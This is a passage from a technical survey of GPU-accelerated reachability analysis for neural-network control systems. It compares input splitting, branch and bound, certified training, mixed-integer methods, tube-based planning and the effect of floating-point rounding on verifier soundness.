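| Whole set, bounded once | 91.94 | 2.1 |
| Eight pieces | 27.56 | 4.8 |
| Twenty gradient steps | 18.18 | 108.4 |

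Splitting the set into eight pieces reduced the volume by a factor of 3.3 and took 2.3 times as long. The gradient steps reduced it by a factor of 5 and took about 50 times as long, but the smaller volume may come from changing the system instead of tightening the bound.

### Cutting the initial set

Input splitting is sound because every initial state lies in at least one piece, so the union of the computed sets contains every reachable state. It tightens the bounds because each relaxation depends on a range, and smaller pieces give smaller ranges. For a ReLU with input range [−1, 1], CROWN's upper line is 0.5 above the function at zero. Splitting the range at zero removes this error, since the ReLU is linear on each side. Splitting it at 0.5 helps less, because the piece from −1 to 0.5 still has an error of 0.33. One split of the initial set cannot divide every ReLU's input range at zero,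 but small pieces leave fewer ReLUs unstable.

The best dimension to cut is the one that causes the most error, which may not be the widest. In x₁ + x₂², with x₁ in [−10, 10] and x₂ in [−1, 1], the x₁ term is linear and needs no relaxation, so cutting its wider range gains nothing. Cutting x₂ at zero reduces the largest gap between the upper and lower lines from 1 to 0.25. For the same reason, Shen and Chou cut the quadrotor's initial set along roll, pitch and yaw, which enter its equations through sines, cosines and tangents.

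Cutting each of d ranges into k parts gives kᵈ pieces, so halving every range of the six-quadrotor swarm would give about 5 × 10²¹ pieces. However, only variables with uncertain initial values need cutting, so the number of pieces depends on how many of those there are.

For Shen and Chou's ten-joint robot arm, only the initial joint speeds are uncertain. The table shows the computed range of the arm tip's position in each direction after splitting, next to the range reached in 100,000 sampled trajectories.

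| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.480 | 0.626 | 1.094 |
| Whole set | 0.841 | 1.226 | 0.053 |
| 64 pieces | 0.812 | 0.976 | 0.119 |
| 512 pieces | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.385 |

With 512 pieces, the computed widths are still 53 and 44 percent above the sampled ones. Splitting removed 54 percent of the excess width in y but only 29 percent in x. Some of the remaining excess is probably there because the samples miss the extremes.

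Halving nine of the ten uncertain ranges gives 512 pieces, but cutting all ten into quarters would give about a million. Between 64 and 512 pieces, each additional piece added about 0.6 milliseconds. At that rate, a million pieces would take around ten minutes.

### Splitting only where it matters

A program can save work by cutting only the pieces that determine the final bound. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, do this with branch and bound for linear plants with neural controllers. They bound each piece with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. If J is the quantity to minimise, such as one coordinate of the next state, then on a box whose diagonal has length D, J is never less than

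J(centre) − L·D/2

Computing L requires solving a semidefinite program, but only once, because the same L is valid for every smaller piece. Bounding each piece then takes only one run of the network at its centre.

The search keeps the lowest value of J found so far. It discards every piece whose lower bound is above that value, since the minimum cannot lie there, and splits up to 512 of the most promising remaining pieces. It stops when the lowest remaining bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best value found.

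Entesari and colleagues always cut the longest edge, which suits this bound because the box's dimensions affect it only through the diagonal. Halving the long edge of a 4 × 1 box reduces the diagonal from 4.12 to 2.24, while halving the short edge reduces it only to 4.03. Neither the rule nor the bound accounts for which variables cause the error.

The table gives results for a five-step run of the double integrator on a CPU. The controller has two hidden layers of ten and five units. The last two columns are for a different controller, trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

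| Tolerance | Time (seconds) | Branches | Time, smaller L | Branches, smaller L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 1,100 | 0.949 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1.204 | 4,300 | 1.064 | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.518 | 8,800 | 1.226 | 2,900 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the running time by only about 50 percent. The times for the original controller closely fit a fixed 0.91 seconds plus 0.07 milliseconds per branch. The fixed part is probably mostly time spent solving the semidefinite programs, so the extra precision takes little time once L is known. On the same problem, Reach-LP with CROWN and a sample-guided splitting method took 0.89 seconds, and Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds.

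The tolerance applies to a single step. Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so wrapping can still loosen the sets over time. To reduce wrapping, Entesari and colleagues rotate each box to match the directions in which simulated states vary most. The simulations affect only the box's orientation, so a poor sample can loosen the set but cannot make it unsound.

The search can still grow exponentially with dimension, as plain splitting does. For L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound guarantees that the search meets the tolerance once every piece has a diagonal of at most 0.02. If no pieces are discarded, that takes about 5,000 pieces for a unit square and 3 trillion for a six-dimensional unit cube. Entesari and colleagues also computed 12 steps for a six-variable quadrotor, but its three initial velocities were uncertain by only ±0.0001, and they do not report the running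 time.

### What gradient refinement changes

Gradient-based optimization can shrink a computed set by adjusting either the relaxation or the system. α-CROWN adjusts only the relaxation, so whenever it shrinks the set, it does so by tightening the bounds.

Adjusting a plan differs from tightening a bound because it changes the reachable set itself. Let the next state be (1 − 0.5u)x, where u is a planned action and x lies in [−1, 1]. The next state lies in [−1, 1] when u = 0 and in [−0.5, 0.5] when u = 1. Both intervals are exact, so changing the plan halves the width without removing any looseness.

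This is legitimate in planning, because the robot can carry out the new plan and the computed set is sound for it. It does not help verify a plan that is already fixed, because the smaller set is not guaranteed to contain the states that the original plan can reach. The new plan may also do the task worse.

Shen and Chou do not say what the 20 gradient steps in their test adjusted, but it was probably the plan. Elsewhere in the paper, they use gradients to refine the best action sequence their planner finds, to make its reachable set smaller, and they never describe slopes that a user can tune. However, they present the result as a way to reduce conservativeness, which would be accurate only if the relaxation had changed. DiffReach could in principle tune its relaxation too, since the common slope of its parallel lines can be anything from 0 to 1.

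Sampling the true reachable set before and after the refinement would show whether the gradient steps mainly tightened the bounds or changed the system. If the sampled volume also fell to about a fifth, they mostly changed the system. Without that check, the volume of 18.18 is not evidence that gradient steps tighten bounds better than splitting does. Splitting does not change the plan, so its reduction in volume from 91.94 to 27.56 comes from tighter bounds.

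A GPU can also bound all the pieces at once, whereas gradient steps have to run one after another. Each step took about 5.4 milliseconds, or 2.6 times as long as bounding the set once, which is reasonable because computing a gradient requires a forward and a backward pass. At 0.6 milliseconds per piece, 20 gradient steps take as long as bounding about 180 pieces would, but Shen and Chou report no results for more than eight on this problem.

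### Training networks that are easier to bound

Splitting and gradient refinement add time to every new calculation. Certified training instead adds time once, while the network is learning. For a discrete-time dynamics model, Shen and Chou minimise

prediction error + λ · average of log(1 + V)

The prediction error is the squared difference between predicted and recorded states over several steps. The model receives its own earlier predictions as input, and errors at later steps count more. V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all variables and time steps, and λ controls how much V counts. DiffReach's bounds are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how each network weight affects V.

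Using widths instead of volume keeps the gradients from becoming extremely small or large. The derivative of a box's volume with respect to one width is the product of all the others. With 12 variables, that product is 10⁻¹¹ if the other widths are 0.1 and 10¹¹ if they are 10. The logarithm also limits the influence of very large sets, since its derivative is 1/(1 + V).

Long horizons can still produce enormous sets early in training. Shen and Chou therefore start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon, while shrinking the initial set from a large size to the size they want.

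They train controllers in a similar way, with the same penalty on V, but the first term measures how far the network's controls and the resulting states differ from recordings of an existing controller.

This penalty can shrink the computed sets by making the network easier to bound, for example by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs, or by making the network's true reachable sets smaller. Both effects are desirable in a controller. In a dynamics model, however, shrinking the true reachable sets can make the model less accurate, because the physical system does not change when the model does.

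A one-variable model shows the risk. Suppose an object stays where it is, so the correct model is x(t+1) = x, and the program fits x(t+1) = a·x. Let the recorded positions have a mean square of 1, and let the initial set be ±0.05. Over one step, the loss is

(a − 1)² + λ log(1 + 0.1a)

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the best a from about 0.995 to about 0.954, and the width of the model's set after ten steps falls from 96 percent to 63 percent of the correct width. DiffReach's bound would be sound for the model but would leave out positions that the real object can occupy.

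Shen and Chou partly guard against this by running samples through the true dynamics, not the learned model, and comparing them with the computed sets. If the model shrinks distances too much, its sets could be smaller than the sampled region. They tested dynamics models and controllers for the block-pushing and quadrotor tasks on 1,000 random initial sets. Certified training made predictions and tracking only slightly worse, and the computed sets were much closer to the sampled volumes than those of ordinary networks. They used only 64 samples per initial set, so the test could miss a modest amount of shrinkage.

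The same principle applies to the controller with the smaller Lipschitz constant in Entesari and colleagues' test. At the smallest tolerance, its search needed a third as many branches. But its control law is also different, so part of the reduction may be because the system is easier to analyse.

### Adding variables instead of pieces

Lifted interval refinement adds redundant variables to restore some of the relations between variables that a box discards. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], and a tool also tracks their sum s, which lies in [0, 0.5]. Since x₁ = s − x₂ and x₂ is never negative, the tool can lower the upper bound on x₁ from 1 to 0.5. It repeats this refinement throughout the run, each time before it computes how fast the bounds change.

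Linear programs give the tightest ranges that the redundant variables allow, but a tool must solve two of them for every variable each time it trims the box. In *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan replace the linear programs with interval arithmetic. Their method takes relations such as s − x₁ − x₂ = 0, adds combinations of pairs of relations, solves each one for every variable in it, and keeps the smallest resulting range for each variable. They prove that adding another redundant variable never makes the trimming looser.

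They built the method on immrax and tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables.

| Redundant variables | Linear programs, seconds | Linear programs, final size | Interval method, seconds | Interval method, final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.78 | 29.41 | 0.026 | 29.41 |
| 4 | 14.38 | 3.99 | 0.021 | 4.78 |
| 6 | 23.55 | 1.32 | 0.027 | 1.66 |

With six redundant variables, the interval method's final set is 25 percent larger, but takes less than 0.06 seconds to compute instead of 24 seconds. Increasing the number of redundant variables from two to six made the set about 18 times smaller and barely changed the running time.

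The method slows down sharply on larger systems. Gould and colleagues used it to prove that a platoon of vehicles avoids an obstacle, adding two redundant variables to the four state variables of each vehicle. With three vehicles, it took 0.03 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for CORA. With nine vehicles, the times were about equal, and with 12 the interval method took 35 seconds and CORA took 12.9 seconds. In theory, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of vehicles, so doubling from 6 to 12 should multiply the time by 16, and the measured factor was 18. Ordinary boxes took less than 0.03 seconds at every size but could not prove the platoon safe.

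Neither test includes a neural network. The platoon calculation also uses Euler's method without bounding its error, so its proofs have the same gap as immrax's vehicle example.

### Mixed-integer sets

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) encodes each ReLU exactly in a mixed-integer linear program, together with piecewise-linear bounds on the plant. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each state variable.

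To prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, FABRIC computes sets forward from the initial states for most of the run, and backward from the unsafe region for the last few steps. The system is safe if no forward set intersects the unsafe region and the last forward set intersects none of the backward sets. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs an under-approximate backward set, one containing only states that are certain to reach the goal.

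The first backward set is very loose because the only initial constraint on the earlier state is that it lies in the system's operating domain. FABRIC then uses this set as a smaller domain, tightens all the relaxations, and repeats. On a six-variable attitude controller with three layers of 128 units, this reduced the volume of the five-step backward set from 25,700 to 125 but increased the time from 146 seconds to 627. An earlier method took 2,257 seconds and returned a volume of 373,000, or 63 percent of the operating domain. That method often hit the time limit on individual solver calls, which made its sets looser.

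The next table compares FABRIC with forward analysis alone, for the largest controller on each problem. Times are in seconds on a desktop CPU.

| Problem | Hidden layers | Time steps | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 of 200 units | 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 1 of 1,000 units | 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 3 of 128 units | 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

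One forward run can prove both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. By that measure, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, but takes about twice as long on attitude control and eight times as long on the cart.

On the unicycle, FABRIC replaces only the last three of the 50 steps. If its times include the other 47, the forward method must spend most of its 2,928 seconds near the end of the run, where it has to bound more steps jointly. Dividing the forward run differently might therefore also save time. The backward sets cover only states inside the operating domain. Akinwande and colleagues list a domain for the unicycle that allows speeds up to 1, but the vehicle starts at about 1.5. The listed limit may be a misprint. It would not affect the proof if the vehicle has slowed to below 1 by the last three steps, since the goal region requires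 a speed below 1 at the end of the run.

Hybrid zonotopes, which also store on/off choices as binary variables, keep the whole set instead of reducing it to a box. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies them to networks that carry memory from one time step to the next. The user limits the number of binary variables. The program uses CROWN on a GPU to compute bounds [l, u] on each ReLU's input, then ranks the unstable units by |l|u/2, the area of the triangle that would replace the exact ReLU. It keeps the units with the largest triangles exact until it reaches the limit, and relaxes the rest. A ReLU with range [−1, 1] scores 0.5, so it takes priority over one with range [−0.1, 0.5], which scores 0.025.

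Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit covers every unstable unit. In the paper's main example, a network with four memory units models two carts joined by springs, and a network with eight memory units controls them. By the fifth time step, nine ReLUs are unstable, so nine binary variables give the exact set. These variables allow up to 512 on/off combinations, and checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program. The paper gives no running times. A controller with 200 ReLUs evaluates ReLUs 10,000 times in 50 steps. If a tenth of those evaluations were unstable, an exact set would need 1,000 binary variables.

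## Real-time control and the limits of the guarantee

A robot that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds to choose each plan. Mixed-integer solvers are usually too slow for that, but a tool that bounds a whole batch of sets in a few milliseconds can compare the reachable sets of many plans before the robot moves.

### Scoring plans by their reachable sets

Shen and Chou build such a planner on DiffReach. It uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few actions, and plans again from wherever the robot ends up. Each time, the planner samples many action sequences and gives each one the score

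Σ c(x_t, u_t) + C · max(0, −G(R_t))

c is the task cost at each predicted state, such as the distance to the goal, and R_t is the computed reachable set at step t. G is at least zero when that set meets the safety requirement. G could be the clearance between the set and an obstacle, or a size limit minus the set's actual size. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest score, then uses gradient steps to shrink the reachable set of the best plan found.

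The penalty makes unsafe plans less likely to be chosen but does not rule them out. Suppose plan A has a task objective of 10, where lower is better, and its reachable set overlaps an obstacle by 0.02 metres, while plan B has an objective of 12 and stays clear. With a penalty weight of C = 50, plan A totals 11 and is chosen over plan B, but raising C to 200 brings its total to 14, so plan B is chosen instead. A plan is certified only if its penalty is zero, so a robot that relies on the guarantee has to check this before it moves, and needs a safe fallback for when no plan passes. A certified plan is proved safe only up to its last step.

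Shen and Chou tested the planner in simulation on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block around a forbidden region and flying a quadrotor past a sphere. They compared three combinations of planner and model under no, small and large disturbances. They plot the success rates in a bar chart but give no percentages in the text.

| Planner | Model training | No or small disturbances | Large disturbances |
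|---|---|---|---|
| Uses reachable sets | certified | similar to the others | highest success rate |
| Ignores reachable sets | certified | similar to the others | lower |
| Ignores reachable sets | ordinary | similar to the others | much lower, especially for the quadrotor |

Certified training, which penalises large reachable sets while the network learns, therefore seems to account for part of the improvement. The comparison does not include a planner that uses reachable sets with an ordinary model, so it does not show how much the planner helps without certified training. In one failure of the third combination, the planner put the pusher too close to the block, and an accidental touch knocked the block too far off course for the robot to recover.

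The planner also ran on a real Kuka robot arm pushing the block. It produced about ten plans per second, or five with gradient refinement, which added roughly 100 milliseconds to each plan. Shen and Chou describe this evaluation as qualitative and report no success rate, so it shows that the calculation is fast enough for a slow pushing task, but not how often the robot succeeds or leaves its computed sets.

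### Planning the feedback as well

DiffReach's planner computes reachable sets for a fixed list of actions, so the sets include deviations that a robot would normally correct. Fang and colleagues instead optimise a path and a feedback controller together. Their program, GPUSLS-LEO, computes a tube around the path that must contain the robot despite bounded disturbances.

It first linearises the dynamics around the planned path. Let e be the robot's deviation from the path at one step, and v the correction that the controller adds to the planned control. The next deviation is

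A·e + B·v + d

where A and B are matrices of derivatives at the planned point. The term d contains outside disturbances, such as wind, and the linearisation error, which is the difference between the true dynamics and their linear approximation. Many real-time controllers ignore this error, which makes their tubes unsound for the nonlinear system.

The controller uses system-level synthesis to plan a linear response to each disturbance in advance. The tube at each step is the sum of the remaining effects of all earlier disturbances. For a one-variable system with A = B = 1 and a disturbance d within ±0.01, the deviation e can reach ±0.1 after ten steps without feedback. With the correction v = −0.5e, it stays within ±0.02.

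This also avoids most of the wrapping effect, because the program keeps each disturbance's contribution separate and does not restart from a box. It puts a box around the tube only to find the range over which it must bound the linearisation error.

### Turning CROWN's slopes into an error bound

For plants given by equations, Fang and colleagues bound the linearisation error with second derivatives. They use CROWN for neural dynamics, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined where a unit switches on, so they cannot be used to bound the error.

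Let q be the state and control together, q̄ the planned point, and J the matrix of the network's derivatives at q̄. The linearisation error is

r(q) = f(q) − f(q̄) − J(q − q̄)

CROWN gives W_L·q + b_L ≤ f(q) ≤ W_U·q + b_U over the box. Substituting these bounds for f(q) gives

r(q) ≥ (W_L − J)q + b_L + Jq̄ − f(q̄)

r(q) ≤ (W_U − J)q + b_U + Jq̄ − f(q̄)

Both right-hand sides are linear in q, so the program can find the minimum of the first and the maximum of the second from the signs of their coefficients. The closer CROWN's slopes are to J, the less the bounds vary over the box.

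For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], linearised at q̄ = 0.5, J is 1 and the linear approximation is q. The error r = ReLU(q) − q ranges from 0 to 1. CROWN's upper line, (q+1)/2, gives r ≤ (1−q)/2, which is at most 1, and its lower line, q, gives r ≥ 0. The resulting interval, [0, 1], is exact in this case but not centred on zero. A method that required symmetric errors would have to use [−1, 1], which is twice as wide. GPUSLS-LEO shifts the centre of the tube instead.

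### How much the tubes widen

On a satellite with seven state variables, accounting for the linearisation error widened the tubes by only 4 percent. These tubes were 20 percent narrower than those from an earlier method that used one worst-case curvature for the whole state space. All 84 simulated runs stayed inside the tubes, including 64 with adversarial disturbances.

For a neural model of the block-pushing task, by contrast, accounting for the error made the tubes 99 percent wider. The extra width was necessary, because simulated runs left the narrower tubes. Forcing the errors to be symmetric widened the tubes by another 25 percent. Penalising the error while choosing the path made them 8 percent narrower.

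Because the bounds are differentiable, an optimiser can also move the planned point to where the linearisation error is smaller. In every test, gradient steps did slightly better than trying random nearby points for the same length of time. Starting from random points, gradient steps reduced the error bound by 16 percent for the satellite and 29 percent for a quadrotor, compared with 12 and 27 percent for the random search.

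Planning the feedback helps most on long runs. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, GPUSLS-LEO's tubes stayed bounded over 7,500 steps. When Fang and colleagues ran immrax, the interval tool, on the same closed-loop system, its sets diverged after a few steps. On a 40-step run, the tubes covered 91 percent less area in position than those from control contraction metrics, a method that certifies a controller over the entire state space. However, that method's result applies to any path, while GPUSLS-LEO's applies only to the path it planned.

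The largest test had 14 coupled quadrotors with 168 state variables, while the fastest rate, 67 Hz, was for the satellite. That is the rate of single solver iterations, which take 15 milliseconds each, and the solver may need many of them to finish a plan. The last column below shows how many iterations fit into one time step of the model.

| System | State variables | Milliseconds per iteration | Time step (ms) | Iterations per step |
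|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 | 1,000 | 66 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 20 | 150 | 7 |
| Eight coupled quadrotors | 96 | 88 | 100 | 1 |
| Neural block-pushing model | 5 | 762 | 1,000 | 1 |

Fang and colleagues propose running one iteration per control update and improving the plan as the robot moves. This is a standard technique, but their soundness proof assumes that the path, controller and error bounds are consistent with one another. The solver updates them in turn, so if it stops early, it may have computed the error bounds for an older, narrower tube. A final pass could fix this by holding the path and controller constant and recomputing the tube in time order, because the tube at each step depends only on errors from earlier steps. The published algorithm does not include this pass.

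### A proof about a model

Both programs prove statements about a model of the robot. Shen and Chou state that their planner's guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and Fang and colleagues say they do not formally account for learning error.

More training data may not remove this error. Shen and Chou's planning model for the quadrotor tracks only position. Two drones that receive the same command at the same position but at different speeds will end up in different places, so no model that uses only position and command can predict both correctly. For the block-pushing task, the training data come from a simulator, so differences between simulated and real friction probably add to the error on the real arm.

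A similar problem can arise even when the equations are known. Fang and colleagues convert continuous motion to discrete steps with Euler's method, which ignores acceleration when it updates the position. With the planar quadrotor's step of 0.15 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² causes a position error of 2.25 centimetres per step. The disturbances in their test affect only the drone's velocities, so they do not directly cover this error. The program also treats the starting state as exact, whereas DiffReach starts from a box that can include sensing errors.

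If the model error has a proven bound, the tools can include it as another disturbance. Suppose an object stays still, its starting position is known to within ±0.05, and the model's error is at most 0.01 per step. After ten steps without feedback, the reachable set has to cover ±0.15, three times the original range. Finding such a bound is hard because a low average error on test data does not rule out a large error somewhere, and even the largest error in the test set may be exceeded later.

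Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the limit from recorded errors. An engineer could run the real robot n times, record the model's largest error in each run, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability of δ, the limit is the error at position ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, that is the 95th error in the list. If the next run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit, averaged over possible sets of recordings.

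This turns a worst-case guarantee into a probabilistic one. The reachable set is still sound for every error within the limit, but up to 5 percent of runs may exceed it, possibly by a lot. A failure probability of one in a thousand requires at least 999 recorded runs, and one in a million requires 999,999. Using the largest error in each run also matters, because a limit that holds for 95 percent of individual steps could be exceeded at some step in as many as half of all ten-step runs.

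Planning can also invalidate the calibration. Shen and Chou train their dynamics models on random interactions, but a planner chooses actions that the model predicts will work well. Some of those predictions look good only because the model is wrong about those actions. Errors recorded under random actions can therefore underestimate the errors under planned ones, so the calibration runs should use the planner, with the same tasks and settings.

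### Rounding errors

A proof can also fail because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The 32-bit floating-point numbers that GPUs commonly use have about seven significant decimal digits, and the next one after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to an interval that contains only 16,777,216, ordinary rounding returns 16,777,216 for both ends, so the interval excludes the true answer, 16,777,217. Outward rounding rounds the lower end down to 16,777,216 and the upper end up to 16,777,218, so the interval includes it.

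Such errors are usually tiny relative to a robot's model error, but they can matter when large numbers nearly cancel or when a bound barely clears its threshold. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) introduces JET, a GPU solver that rounds every interval outward. Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four existing verifiers on nine small problems from a benchmark designed to expose wrong answers. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem and switched off the preliminary searches for counterexamples.

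| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was an unsafe network reported as safe. PyRAT rounds outward on the CPU but not on the GPU, and only the GPU version gave wrong answers. However, the CPU version timed out on the two problems that the GPU version got wrong, so we can't tell from this comparison whether outward rounding would have prevented the errors. JET gave no wrong answers but solved only two problems, and NeuralSAT solved eight.

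Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they do not test that explanation separately, and a programming error in the search could produce the same result. Running a known counterexample through the network and comparing its output with the verifier's bound could help identify the cause. If the bound excluded the true output by a ten-millionth, rounding would be the likely cause, while a gap of 0.1 would point to a bug. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used a counterexample search and a mixed-integer solver. Its results here show a risk in one configuration and do not give an error rate for normal use.

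Mixed-integer solvers also make rounding errors. On a robot-arm problem, Tsao and Talbot found that three of the six angles returned by Gurobi, a widely used solver, were outside the intervals computed by a rigorous solver. The differences were only about 10⁻¹⁴ radians, which would rarely change a safety result.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is more favourable to bound propagation, the family of methods that includes CROWN. According to the paper, these methods account for floating-point computation and correctly bound the value that exact arithmetic would give. This is hard to reconcile with α,β-CROWN's mistakes if rounding caused them. Differences between programs may partly explain the conflict, since Tsao and Talbot note that some bound-propagation tools use outward rounding, on both CPUs and GPUs.

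The three tools most relevant to GPU reachability probably do not:

- **immrax** did not bound rounding errors when Harapanahalli and colleagues published it, and the documentation for immrax's interval functions mentions no rounding option.
- **DiffReach** relies on JAX and jax_verify, and Shen and Chou describe no treatment of rounding. Their check on the Taylor-model remainder covers the error of the polynomial, but the computer performs the check itself in rounded arithmetic.
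- **auto_LiRPA** works on computation graphs from PyTorch, as the auto_LiRPA documentation explains, and Tsao and Talbot say that PyTorch has no controlled rounding modes. The library could still add a safety margin to its bounds. If rounding caused α,β-CROWN's wrong answers, any such margin was too small.

Any such error would also affect CROWN-Reach, which, according to Sasaki and colleagues, uses auto_LiRPA to bound its controllers. Careful arithmetic in the plant calculation cannot correct a controller bound that is already too narrow.

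Adding a margin for rounding error would loosen the bounds only slightly. When a program multiplies 96 pairs of 32-bit numbers and adds the results, the rounding error is at most about six millionths of the sum of the products' absolute values, as long as no number becomes too large or too small to represent normally. The program can compute this limit alongside the bound and widen the interval accordingly, without changing the GPU's rounding mode. Some GPU matrix routines save time by keeping only about three decimal digits of their inputs, and these would need a margin well over a hundred times larger.

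The controller on the robot also rounds its numbers, so a bound that is correct for the exact network may exclude the control the robot applies, especially if the robot's processor adds the terms in a different order from the computer that ran the proof. The margin for a sum of products holds for any order of addition, so a verifier can use the same formula to cover the deployed controller if the precision of the robot's arithmetic is known.
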